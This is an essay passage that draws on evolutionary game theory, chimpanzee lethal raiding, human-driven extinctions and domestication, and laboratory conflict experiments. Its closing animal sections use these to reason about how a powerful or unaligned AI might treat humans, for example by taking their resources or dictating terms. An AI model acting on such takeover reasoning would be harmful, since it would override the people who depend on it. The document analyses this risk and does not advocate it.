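Two rams or two chimpanzees mostly want the same things, so biologists can separate the effects of differences in strength from the effects of differences in aims more easily than historians of colonial conquest can. Most contests between animals of the same species end without serious injury, even though animals can't make treaties.

### Fight or display

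Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, explained this with a game that biologists call hawk-dove. Two animals meet over something worth *V*, measured in the extra offspring it would bring. Each can fight until it wins or gets hurt, like a hawk, or display and retreat if the other attacks, like a dove. An injury costs *D*. With *V* at 10 and *D* at 40, an animal can expect:

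| | The other fights | The other displays |
|---|---|---|
| It fights | −15 | 10 |
| It displays | 0 | 5 |

Natural selection favours whatever behaviour leaves more offspring, so the animals don't need to calculate any of this. A behaviour is evolutionarily stable if, once the whole population has it, a rare mutant that behaves differently can't do better. Always displaying is unstable because a lone fighter would win 10 every time, and always fighting is unstable because a lone displayer would get 0 while the rest averaged −15. The stable behaviour is to fight with probability *V*/*D*, here 25%, so both animals fight in about 6% of meetings. If the value of the prize is greater than the harm from an injury, they always fight.

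Now suppose one animal is visibly larger and would win a fight with probability *x*. If it attacks, the smaller one gains by fighting back only when

(1 − *x*)*V* > *xD*

If the larger animal has a 75% chance of winning, the smaller one would fight only for a prize worth more than three times the harm from an injury. At 90% the prize must be worth more than nine times the harm, and at 99% more than 99 times. If the prize is worth 80 and the harm is 40, two equal animals would always fight. Inequality prevents the fight when one animal has only a 25% chance of winning, because that animal would need a prize worth more than 120 and so would retreat.

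When a strange ram joins a group of Dall sheep, its rank depends partly on the size of its horns, and only rams of about equal size fight. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled a contest in rounds, like two rams butting heads, in which each animal gradually learns which is stronger. The prize was worth 10 points, and an animal lost 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points for losing successive rounds. When the stronger animal was certain to win every round, the weaker one left after losing the first. When the stronger won 70% to 80% of rounds, the weaker one stayed until it had lost the third. When the two were equally strong, 72% of animals stayed until they had lost the fourth.

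Even a difference unrelated to strength can settle a contest. Male swallowtail butterflies in California wait for females on hilltops, and a newcomer usually leaves when the occupant challenges him. In one experiment, two males occupied the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, so that each could treat it as his own. When they were released there together, they had a long, damaging fight.

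Animals that meet repeatedly often form a dominance hierarchy, in which the lower-ranking animal gives way whenever the higher-ranking one challenges it, so there is very little conflict.

### When the weaker animal fights anyway

How much an animal loses by retreating depends on what it can do next. If it can find another territory or breed next year, it loses little. If retreating means it will die or never breed, an injury would leave it hardly any worse off, so *D* is close to zero and even a tiny chance of winning is worth taking. Some male fig wasps have no wings and can mate only inside the fig where they hatched, and they fight each other to the death.

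Maynard Smith and Parker were less sure about red grouse. Males without a territory usually die in the winter, so they should fight hard for one. But aggressive males got larger territories without any obvious increase in injuries, and the theory didn't explain why the birds had not become even more aggressive.

Animals also fight when both think they are the stronger one, as states with hidden strength may do. Whether they fight depends mostly on how accurately they can compare themselves. If two rams can see whose horns are longer, they can avoid a fight even if horn length is a poor guide to who would win. Animals therefore benefit from looking bigger than they are, for example by having a mane, and from detecting when their opponents do the same.

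In theory, the weaker animal could even win by refusing to retreat. In the example with a prize of 10, an animal with a 75% chance of beating an opponent that always fights would average 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, so it does better to retreat. A population in which the larger animal always retreats would therefore be stable. Maynard Smith and Parker thought this unlikely to occur in nature, partly because animals sometimes misjudge their relative size. Refusing to retreat also stops working for the weaker animal when the gap in strength is large enough. With a 90% chance of winning, the larger animal would average 9 − 4 = 5 and would fight.

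### Eight against one

Chimpanzees will attack a neighbour that would rather get away, a behaviour the hawk-dove model leaves out. They live in communities that defend a shared territory, but spend their days in small parties that keep splitting up and merging. A party of ten males can therefore come across a lone chimpanzee from a neighbouring community.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham's imbalance-of-power hypothesis is that natural selection has favoured killing neighbours when doing so carries almost no risk. Wrangham and Glowacki (2012) argue in *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers* that each death weakens the rival community and helps the killers' community win later contests over land, food and females. The killers need not be quarrelling over anything when they attack.

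When parties from two communities are more evenly matched, they usually call at each other or move away. Sometimes they scream and charge for 45 minutes or more, but they seldom touch. In lethal attacks, some attackers may hold the victim down while others bite and beat it. The worst injuries observers have seen on the killers are scratches.

Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities, covering a total of 426 years of observation. They counted 152 killings, of which researchers saw 58, inferred 41 from strong evidence and suspected 53. Of the 99 victims in the seen and inferred cases, 62 belonged to a different community from their attackers. This is a large share for animals that seldom meet their neighbours. At one site, researchers following chimpanzees saw such meetings on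 about 2% of days.

In the 30 killings between communities for which Wilson and colleagues knew the numbers on both sides, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one. That ratio describes only the encounters that ended in a death. To measure how much a numerical advantage raises the risk of a killing, we would also need to know how often a party met a lone neighbour and let it go. Still, the contrast between these lopsided killings and the noisy stand-offs between larger parties is what the hypothesis predicts.

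The choice of victims fits less well. Attackers most often killed infants, and sometimes took one from its mother without killing her, though they seemed able to. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* describes eight males in western Tanzania killing an infant, whose probable mother escaped without serious injury. Killing an infant removes a future rival, but the males may have had a use for the mother, since communities compete for females as well as for land.

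### What the killers gained at Ngogo

The best evidence that chimpanzees gain from killing their neighbours comes from Ngogo, a very large community in Uganda's Kibale National Park. Between 1998 and 2008 its members killed 21 neighbours, 13 of them from an area to the north-east. In 2009 they moved into that area, expanding their territory by 22%, as John Mitani and colleagues reported the following year.

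*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared the three years before the expansion with three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. Fruit had not become more plentiful in the forest, so good fruiting years don't explain the change. The community's males had fathered all its infants, so the males who did the killing shared in the gain.

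These effects are large for a 22% increase in land. Wood and colleagues suggest that infants may also have been safer because fewer neighbours were left to kill them. But the evidence comes from one expansion by one community, with no similar community for comparison, and the years before it may have been unusually bad.

The Ngogo chimpanzees later split into two groups, and some killed others who had been their companions for years. Several adult males who may have linked the community's social circles died in 2014, and a year later two clusters began to avoid each other. By 2018 they were separate groups with their own territories, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the next seven years one group attacked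 the other 24 times and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants.

When the chimpanzees split, the Western group had 83 members and the Central group had 107, and the attackers came from the smaller Western group. The Western group has apparently lost nobody in the fighting and has since overtaken the Central group in both numbers and territory, according to Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree*. In the only earlier split on record, at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, males from the larger community destroyed the smaller one.

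Attackers from a smaller group can still outnumber their victims, because the larger group's members scatter to feed. The Ngogo attacks are therefore consistent with the idea that chimpanzees kill when they outnumber a victim at the moment of attack. But the Central chimpanzees presumably had similar chances to catch Western chimpanzees alone, and none of the recorded killings were theirs, so the balance of numbers doesn't explain which side attacked. The Miami Herald reports that researchers don't fully know the reason, and mentions an attack on the Central group's top male in 2017 and growing boldness among the Western males.

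### Do people cause the killing?

The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson thinks chimpanzees kill mainly because people have disrupted their lives, for example by clearing forest or feeding them. He accepts that they fight over food, but in *Born to Live* he argues that this competition turns deadly when human activity intensifies it, and he rejects the idea that males will take any safe chance to kill a rival. His *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (2023) makes this case by examining the history behind every reported killing.

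Wilson and colleagues tested whether human impact affected the rate of killing across chimpanzee sites. They used three measures of impact: whether people had fed the chimpanzees, the size of the protected area, and the site director's rating of how disturbed the site was. None had a clear effect. A model that used only the number of adult males and the population density had 6.8 times as much support as one that used the three measures. Ngogo had the highest rate of killing, although nobody had ever fed its chimpanzees and its forest was relatively undisturbed. Bossou in Guinea, the site that people had changed most, had no killings, but its community was small and isolated.

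The statistics cast doubt on human impact as a cause of the killing, but they are weaker evidence for what does cause it. The effect of the number of males is no longer clear when Ngogo is excluded, and the effect of density is no longer clear when suspected killings are included. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* reports that a community in Gabon has since had the second-highest rate of killings between communities, after Ngogo, even though it had only seven or eight adult males and a fairly low density.

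In Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive*, Ferguson objects that researchers have to study human impact through the history of each place. This is reasonable, since a single score for disturbance could miss a sudden crisis. But people have affected nearly every site in some way, so a historian who starts from a killing will usually find an earlier disturbance. A fair test would also count the disturbances that were not followed by a killing. Human activity may well make some killings more likely, but Ngogo is strong evidence that chimpanzees also kill each other without it.

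### Why bonobos seldom kill

Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and they too live in communities with several males. Wilson and colleagues found one suspected killing in a combined 92 years of observations of four bonobo communities. There would have been about 33 at the chimpanzees' average rate. The contrast is mainly with East African chimpanzees, since West African chimpanzees killed so seldom that their rate did not differ significantly from that of bonobos.

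Food may partly explain why bonobos rarely kill each other. Where it is plentiful and predictable, apes can feed in larger parties with both sexes, and *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* suggests that this makes encounters between groups more equal. Apes in these parties are also harder to kill because they are seldom alone. On this account, bonobos are consistent with the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, because they rarely have the chance to kill at little risk to themselves.

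But bonobos from different groups often spend long periods together, which must give them some chances to attack a stranger together. They can be aggressive, and *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes a fatal case. Their usual tolerance suggests that they also differ from chimpanzees in what they want from their neighbours, or in how much they lose by having them around.

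### When retreat doesn't end the contest

In the hawk-dove game, an animal that retreats gives up the whole prize, so the winner has no reason to chase the loser. But a chimpanzee that flees will return to the same fruit trees, perhaps with allies, so its neighbours still gain something by killing it.

Call that value *G*, and let *r* be an attacker's chance of being injured. This is an addition to Maynard Smith and Parker's model, but it uses the same reasoning. Attacking a neighbour that wants to escape pays when

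*G* > *rD*

If *D* is 40 and the risk of injury is 25%, attacking is worthwhile only if the neighbour's death is worth more than 10. With eight attackers and a risk of 0.1%, the threshold falls to 0.04. At that level of risk, it is worth killing even a neighbour that would be only a slight rival in future, which would not be worth a serious risk of injury.

Greater inequality can reduce fighting or increase killing, depending on the setting. A weaker ram can walk away, which gives the stronger one what it wanted without a fight. A lone chimpanzee surrounded by eight males can't escape, and it has no way to promise that it will stay out of their territory. The attackers also have little to lose, so there is almost no settlement that both sides would prefer to a fight.

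Chimpanzees can reduce their risk of attack by avoiding places where they might be caught alone. Lone adults tend to stay away from the border between two communities, and Wrangham and Glowacki think that much of the food there probably goes uneaten as a result. The threat of attack can keep a weaker community from using some of its land even on days when nobody fights.

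## What humans did to other species

A chimpanzee can kill a neighbour safely only when it has plenty of help, but people can kill almost any animal safely. This is the widest gap in power between agents that we know of, and it has led to different outcomes for different species. People have wiped out some, bred others in enormous numbers, taken the land of many more and ignored most of the rest.

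### The end of the giants

*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 recent species of plant-eating land mammal whose adults weigh at least a tonne on average. Of these, 11 survive. The 46 that died out include mammoths, giant ground sloths and a marsupial as heavy as a rhinoceros. The extinctions happened at different times in different places.

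| Place | When most of the losses came | What died out |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Scattered over a long period | 21% of large mammals |
| Eurasia | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, depending on the region | 35% |
| Australia | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | 88% |
| The Americas | From 20,000–15,000 years ago to as late as 5,000 years ago | 72% in the north, 83% in the south |
| Madagascar | About 1,000 years ago | Elephant birds and giant lemurs |
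| New Zealand | About 600 years ago | All the moas, which were giant flightless birds |

(The shares for Africa and Eurasia are from Our World in Data, a research website. Those for Australia and the Americas are from a 2006 review by Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky, who counted genera, or groups of closely related species.)

In most places the losses began around or after the arrival of modern humans. They were mildest in Africa, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors the longest. Small animals mostly survived. Among mammals not confined to islands, 80 of the 146 species weighing between 100 kg and a tonne died out, but only 27 of the 3,705 weighing less than a kilogram did.

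Svenning and colleagues attribute the extinctions of large animals to people and find little evidence that climate mattered. Earlier ice ages were just as harsh but didn't kill off large animals disproportionately, and many of the species that died out lived in warm regions or disappeared when the climate was fairly stable. Large animals also breed slowly, so hunters can exterminate them without meaning to. If deaths exceed births by 1% of a herd each year, a herd of 100,000 shrinks to about four in 1,000 years, but a hunter who watched it for 30 years would see it shrink by only about a quarter.

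Many researchers are not convinced that humans were the main cause of the megafauna extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that 23% mainly blamed humans, 23% blamed climate, 20% blamed both, and a third named no main cause. Papers in ecology journals more often blamed humans, and those in journals about the ice ages more often blamed climate, while most archaeology papers took no position. Almost all the studies of islands blamed humans. These counts measure how divided the field is, not how good the evidence is on each side.

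The newer evidence is mixed too. A 2023 study of the genomes of 139 surviving large mammals found that more than 90% of the species had also declined steeply. *Shared fate*, the researchers' own account of the study, reports that human factors explained the declines considerably better than climate did. In 2026 Ben Potter and colleagues analysed animal bones and tools from the earliest widespread cultures in the Americas. According to Popular Archaeology's *Early hunter-gatherers in the Americas likely targeted large prey such as mammoths*, people in these cultures preferred mammoths and giant sloths to smaller animals such as deer, though Potter's team only speculated that this helped to cause the extinctions. In Australia nobody has found a clear kill site. One of the few suggestive finds was a cut in the shin bone of an extinct kangaroo, but *Australia's First Peoples* concludes that someone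 probably made the cut after the bone had dried out or fossilised. *Destructive by nature* cites two recent modelling studies, one of which attributed the extinctions to climate and the other to humans.

I think people were probably the main cause of the extinctions in most places. The best evidence comes from islands. New Zealand's moas had survived many changes of climate, but they vanished within a couple of centuries of the first settlers' arrival. On the continents, the case depends more on the timing of the extinctions and the size of the animals that died out than on direct signs of hunting.

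If hunters exterminated the mammoths, they did so without great power or any wish to exterminate them. They had spears and would have been better off if some mammoths had survived. But a band that spared a pregnant mammoth left it for the next band to eat, so the hunters were like Olson's roving bandits.

### Useful animals

Farmers, unlike roving hunters, own their animals and can expect to eat next year's calves. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) adds up the weight of all living mammals:

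| Group | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Livestock and pets | 59% |
| Humans | 36% |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 3% |
| Wild mammals on land | 2% |

Cattle alone make up 38% of the world's mammal biomass, slightly more than people. Domestic dogs weigh about as much in total as all wild land mammals. Researchers disagree about how to estimate the biomass of wild mammals, but Our World in Data expects the wild share to stay well below 10% under any reasonable method.

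Livestock added to the total mass of mammals as well as replacing wild animals. About 100,000 years ago, all land mammals together weighed perhaps 120 million tonnes, and today mammals weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. People supported the extra animals with fertiliser, better crops, fossil fuels and cleared land. The early figure is uncertain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticises the media and campaigners for largely ignoring that uncertainty.

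The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627. Its tame descendants number more than a billion. In reproductive terms, cattle are among the most successful large animals that have ever lived, but people decide where they live, whether they breed and when they die. This is subjugation, and it has been bad for many individual animals, including meat chickens, most of which farmers kill at about six weeks old.

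Usefulness protects a species only until people find something better. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, but only about three million by 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them. Their owners stopped breeding them, without fighting them or wishing them harm.

### Animals on useful land

Most wild species provide no product that people want, so the main threat to them is that people want their habitat. IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, concluded in 2019 that changes in land use had damaged nature on land more than anything else since 1970, followed by hunting, logging and other harvesting. In the sea, fishing had done the most damage. A farmer who clears a forest is usually not hostile to the animals in it. In the terms used earlier, the replacement value of their land is higher than the value of anything they could provide.

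Large animals are a partial exception. According to Svenning and colleagues, in many poorer countries they often disappear before their habitat does, leaving forests with few big animals. So hunting still threatens species that people like to eat or whose horns and tusks they can sell.

The effects of hunting and farming are hard to separate in places where people do both. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* covered 73 sites in a dry forest region of Brazil. The combined weight of the medium-sized and large mammal species expected at a site had fallen by 77% on average, and large species had suffered most. The sites that had lost the least were in protected areas.

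Some species have escaped human domination. People have barely affected many deep-sea animals, because until recently people had no use for the sea floor. Rats do well in cities even though people spend a lot of money trying to kill them. They breed fast and hide well, so exterminating them would cost more than it is worth.

### Why we don't trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023), in a post for AI Impacts, thinks the usual explanation for why humans don't trade with ants is broadly wrong. That explanation is that ants are too weak to have anything to offer, and that we could take anything they did have. People often bring up ants in reply to those who expect a powerful AI to trade with us.

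Ants could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks inside walls, carry glue into cracks or chase other insects off crops. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. She estimates that such a colony could pick up about 70 grams of crumbs a day, enough to keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for less than a human cleaner would charge. We can use force to kill ants, but not to make them do this work.

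She argues that trade with ants fails because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. They may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Both sides would gain if we could offer the ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen. She thinks the comparison with AI fails on the most important point, because an AI could talk to us.

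In northern Mozambique, honey hunters call a wild bird, the greater honeyguide, with a trill and a grunt. The bird leads them to a bees' nest, they take the honey, and it eats the wax they leave behind. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues reported in 2016 that the call raised the hunters' chance of finding a nest from 17% to 54%. Humans are far more powerful than honeyguides, but neither side controls the other, and they trade because they can communicate.

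One good reply to Grace is that a creature that understands offers also understands threats. Suppose we could tell the ants to leave the kitchen or die. They would leave, and we would save the honey. Grace counts even this as a gain from trade, since the ants avoid being killed, but they end up worse off than if we had never moved in. People can communicate with horses and dogs well enough to give them orders, and people own them. Europeans could talk to the peoples they colonised, and often did so to dictate terms.

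The other reply is that a stronger agent may be able to build better workers. If someone invented a tiny robot that did the colony's work for $2 a day, nobody would pay the ants more than that, and they need $3 a day to eat. Comparative advantage wouldn't save them, just as it didn't save the horses. Honeyguides have faced a mild version of this problem, as their partnership with humans has faded in many places where people can buy sugar.

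Grace accepts part of this second point. She writes that at some stage we will be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us. But she sees no reason why this should happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche jobs for a while. This is plausible and matters for the early years, but it is less reassuring about an AI that can design and build its own machines.

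### Protection, and how late it came

People sometimes limit their exploitation of other species, and whaling is the best-documented example. For decades, the restraint was selfish. Governments set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 largely to keep the industry in business. It set catch limits too high, and Soviet fleets secretly ignored them. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. By the time the commission protected blue whales in the 1960s, less than 1% of the original Antarctic population remained.

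Part of the trouble was that nobody owned the whales. But the mathematician Colin Clark pointed out in 1973 that an owner might have wiped them out too. Suppose a company owns 1,000 whales that increase by 5% a year. It can kill all 1,000 now, or 50 every year for ever. With a yearly discount factor δ, the second plan is worth

50/(1 − δ)

whales killed today, which is more than 1,000 only if δ is above 0.95. So a stationary bandit needs much more patience when its subjects breed slowly. (The last few whales cost more to find, which may save them.)

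The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend all commercial whaling. By then vegetable oil and petroleum had replaced whale oil in most products, many countries had already given up whaling as unprofitable, and a popular campaign had persuaded millions of people that whales mattered for their own sake. Concern for whales probably decided the outcome, but there was little money left to lose. Some populations have recovered well. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic have increased from a few hundred to about 25,000.

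On land, too, protection came late and some species have since recovered. The United States passed its Endangered Species Act in 1973, nearly 60 years after the last passenger pigeon died in a zoo. In Europe, Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s wolves have increased by more than 1,800%, and beavers and bison by more than 16,000% each. They credit greater tolerance of these animals and note that such recoveries are mostly in rich regions. The percentages are large because the starting populations were tiny, and all living European bison descend from just 12 captive animals.

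Wealth makes it easier for Europeans to tolerate wolves, since few now depend on a flock of sheep that a wolf might eat. But that tolerance can end. In 2025, the European Union lowered the wolf's legal protection after complaints from farmers. Like Hume's inferior creatures, wolves keep what they have only as long as humans allow it, and they had no say in the decisions to protect them or to reduce that protection.

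### How well the comparison fits

An unaligned agent would lack the concern that helped save the whales, so in this respect the human record is too optimistic a guide to how it would behave. People have cared at least a little about animals for as long as we have records, and they still did most of what this section describes.

In another respect, the record is too grim a guide to how an AI would treat us. Humans evolved to like meat and came to want fur, feathers and ivory. An AI would have no such tastes unless its training happened to produce them, so there is little reason to expect it to hunt or farm us. Habitat loss is a better guide, because almost any agent that needs land or energy could have a use for a forest, whether or not it has any interest in the animals living there.

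Unlike animals, people could negotiate with an AI. They might well reach deals with it, especially while it still needs people to run its power stations and chip factories. But the peoples of the American plains could also negotiate, and they still lost most of their land.

The hunters who killed the mammoths were also split into thousands of separate bands, none of which could have saved the herds alone. A single dominant AI could preserve on its own whatever it expected to need later, as a farmer keeps breeding stock, so it would have less excuse than the hunters for destroying something useful by accident. Several AIs competing for the same resources might use them up, as the hunters did.

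## Laboratory contests in which the weaker side can fight harder

A poor country can put a larger share of its resources into fighting than its rich neighbour does. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer sides have good reason to do this, and that they often end a struggle closer in wealth to their richer opponents than they began. He thought this helped to explain why political struggles often move income from the rich to the poor. Economists have since tested the idea in experiments where people play for small sums of money and the experimenters can set each side's strength exactly.

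### Producing or fighting

In Hirshleifer's model, two sides each divide their resources between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into one pot, and they share it according to how much each has spent on fighting. In the notation of Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, a worked version of the model with the same title, side 1 spends *F*₁ on fighting, side 2 spends *F*₂, and side 1's share of the pot is

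*p*₁ = *F*₁ᵐ / (*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ)

The exponent *m* measures the decisiveness of conflict. A side that spends twice as much on fighting as its opponent gets twice the opponent's share if *m* is 1, four times if *m* is 2 and 16 times if *m* is 4.

In the simplest case, each unit of resources spent on production adds one unit to the pot, whichever side spends it. If the two sides have *R* between them, the pot is *I* = *R* − *F*₁ − *F*₂. When side 1 moves one more unit into fighting, the pot shrinks by one, which costs side 1 its share of that unit, *p*₁. Its share of the remaining pot rises by *mp*₁*p*₂/*F*₁. It does best to keep going until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, and the same is true of side 2, so

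*F*₁ = *mp*₂*I* and *F*₂ = *mp*₁*I*

The two sides must then spend the same amount. If side 1 spent more, it would have the larger share, but by these equations the side with the larger share spends less. So each gets half the pot, and each spends

*mR* / (2(1 + *m*))

on fighting. With *m* at 1 and resources of 120 and 80, each side spends 50 on fighting. The richer side produces 70, the poorer one produces 30, and each takes 50 from the pot. The poorer side has put 63% of its resources into fighting and the richer one 42%. The richer side could easily outspend its opponent, but it would be shrinking a pot that is mostly its own work. Together they have also thrown away half of the 200 they could have produced.

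This equality holds only if the poorer side has enough resources to match its opponent's spending. The poorer side can't do so when the richer side has more than (2 + *m*)/*m* times as much, which is 3 times for *m* = 1 and 2 times for *m* = 2. Above that ratio, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and still falls behind. The table shows what each side ends up with.

| Resources at the start | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 4 |
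|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 80 | 50 and 50 | 33 and 33 | 20 and 20 |
| 160 and 40 | 61 and 49 | 69 and 30 | 84 and 15 |
| 180 and 20 | 94 and 43 | 113 and 22 | 132 and 10 |

When resources are extremely unequal, the two sides no longer end up with equal incomes, but the paradox can still hold. With *m* at 1, a side that starts with nine times as much as the other finishes with only about twice as much, and the poorer side more than doubles what it had. Even a side with 99 times the resources would end up with only nine times the income. The richer side extends its lead only when conflict is decisive enough, which in this simplest case means *m* above 3. In the bottom right of the table, its lead grows from nine times to almost 14 times.

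The model gives the richer side more resources but no better weapons. If we add an assumption that each unit the richer side spends on fighting is as effective as four of the poorer side's, the outcome changes. With *m* at 1 and resources of 120 and 80, the richer side spends 33 on fighting and takes two-thirds of the pot, while the poorer side spends 67 and takes one-third. Much of the European advantage in colonial wars was of this kind, and an AI's advantage might be too.

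Trade also weakens the result. In Hirshleifer's full model, each side's work can make the other's more productive. The poorer side then has more reason to produce, because its scarce labour adds more to their joint income, and it fights less than its opponent. When this dependence is moderate (*s* = 2 in Heley's equations), the side with 60% of the resources gets about 54% of the income instead of half.

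The assumption that neither side can protect any of its output is just as important. A rich side that can protect its output well has less to fear from a poor neighbour. In *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2019) assume that only part of each side's output is at risk. They conclude that whether the two can live in peace without arms depends on how secure their output is, how destructive a war would be, and how unequal they are at the start.

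### Do people play this way?

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. In each round, both members of a pair divided their own resources between production and fighting. Some participants kept the same partner throughout, and others changed partners every round. The experiments also varied how decisive fighting was.

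Overall, people chose much as the model predicts for self-interested players, rather than maximizing the pair's combined income. They produced less when the rules rewarded fighting more. Under some of the rules, the gap between the partners' incomes was smaller than the gap between their starting resources, as the paradox requires.

The subjects were a little more peaceful than the model predicts, though, especially with a fixed partner and in the sixteenth round. When one partner fought less than predicted, the other tended to as well. Durham and colleagues think the partners were learning to cooperate. In a later experiment by Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2014), some groups that played repeatedly even stopped fighting altogether, often after fighting a lot at the start.

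Other experiments have found that people fight more than self-interest requires. Sheremeta reviewed experiments on contests between groups and found that in almost all of these experiments, people spent significantly more on fighting than the theory predicts. Most changes in the rules still moved their spending in the predicted direction. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, gave people unequal resources and let them bargain before fighting. Most spent too much on preparing to fight, yet many then compromised even when fighting would have paid them more. So the model predicts which rules produce more fighting better than it predicts how much people will fight.

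The evidence is also limited. Abbink tried to survey every laboratory study of conflict by economists and found only about fifteen, the earliest from the late 1990s. Abbink notes that the results may apply less well outside the laboratory because the setting is artificial. Players in these games cannot lose a home or a child, and the risk of such losses often makes weak parties fight hardest.

### Bargaining with a stronger partner

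In the bargaining model of war, two unequal sides have as wide a range of possible deals as two equal ones, but they may find it harder to agree on one. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, let people of equal or unequal fighting strength bargain before a possible fight. When the players chose their own demands, they fought more often if their strengths were unequal. When they could only accept or reject a division proposed from outside, inequality did not affect how often they fought.

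Herbst and colleagues attribute the extra fighting to uncertainty about what the other side will demand. Two equally strong sides can both see that half is the obvious demand. If one side is three times as strong, it might ask for 60%, 75% or 90%, and the weaker side has to guess which. A mediator who names a figure can therefore prevent fights between unequal parties, even without the power to enforce it.

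A mediator is less useful when the balance of power is about to change. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested Fearon's account of preventive war in the laboratory. Player A offered player B part of a pot. If B refused, each paid a fifth of a pot, and a lottery gave one of them the whole pot in that round and every later one. A had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance from then on, so B would be much weaker after the first round.

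Two groups of 36 people played. In one, the game had a 30% chance of continuing after each round, and A could in theory buy peace by offering B 73% of the first pot. In the other, the chance was 70%, and B had reason to refuse even the whole pot because A couldn't promise to be generous later.

| First-round offers that B refused | Short future (30%) | Long future (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
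| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 70% of the pot, first time through | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of at least 70% of the pot, second time through | 35% | 61% |

Across all offers, the likelihood that the game would go on made no difference to B's rejection rate the first time through, and the 12-point difference the second time could be due to chance. The clearest evidence of preventive war is in the last two rows, which show that both times through, B turned down generous offers far more often when the game was likely to go on.

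When the future was short, the theory predicted no refusals, but people refused half the offers. A usually offered too little, averaging 63% the second time through when it should have offered 73%. Much of the fighting in that group was therefore a failure of ordinary bargaining, and there would have been less of it if A had understood B's position better. In the long-future group, even a perfectly informed A could not have kept a self-interested B from fighting.

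### When victory lasts

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, found that people may fight even when neither side is rising or declining. In their experiment, 72 students at UCLA played in pairs for a pot of 100 points a round. Each player had to spend 30 points on arms, and the two then split the pot unless either chose to fight. A fight destroyed 30 points of that round's pot and gave the rest to one player at random. In every later round, the winner took the whole pot without having to spend points on arms, and the loser got nothing.

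| Chance of another round | Expected points from peace | Expected points from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that stayed at peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

People fought much more in the two games where the chance of another round was above one-third, which is when fighting is the better choice. Even when peace paid four times as much, players chose to fight about a quarter of the time. Because one player can start a fight alone, this was enough for half the pairs to end up fighting.

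A longer future usually helps people cooperate, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where someone who cheats has to face the victim again. In this game the loser can't retaliate, so a longer future only makes victory more valuable. Players fight to avoid the cost of staying armed during peace. If arms had been free, splitting the pot would have been better than fighting, however long the game lasted.

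The two players in each pair were equally strong, but McBride and Skaperdas also worked out when unequal sides would fight. If the sides can pay each other to keep the peace, their odds of winning don't affect whether they fight, as long as total spending on arms is the same. A pair with odds of 95 to 5 would go to war under the same conditions as an even pair.

Decisiveness makes war more likely in this model because it leads both sides to arm more heavily, which makes peace more expensive. If a war destroys 20% of one round's pot and both sides choose how much to spend on arms, they fight when their discount factor is above about 0.26 if *m* is 1, and above about 0.17 if *m* is 2. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on the same experiment, argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic if heavier arming also makes war more destructive, because that gives the two sides more reason to cooperate.

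A lasting victory can also undo the paradox of power. In Hirshleifer's contest between sides with resources of 160 and 40, with *m* at 1, the sides get 61 and 49 in every round if they go on sharing the pot. Suppose we change the contest so that the resources each side puts into fighting determine its chance of removing the other for good, and the winner has all 200 in every later round. If both sides weigh the future four times as heavily as the present (a discount factor of 0.8), both put everything into fighting. The richer side then wins 80% of the time (160/200). If *m* is 2 and both sides are slightly more patient, it wins 94% of the time.

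At that discount factor, with *m* at 1, the richer side can expect a total of 640 from the final fight and 306 from sharing the pot forever. The poorer side can expect 160 from the fight and 247 from sharing. So the richer side has good reason to try to end the contest, while the poorer side does better if it never ends.

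## A shared fund with a boss or a king: people and language models

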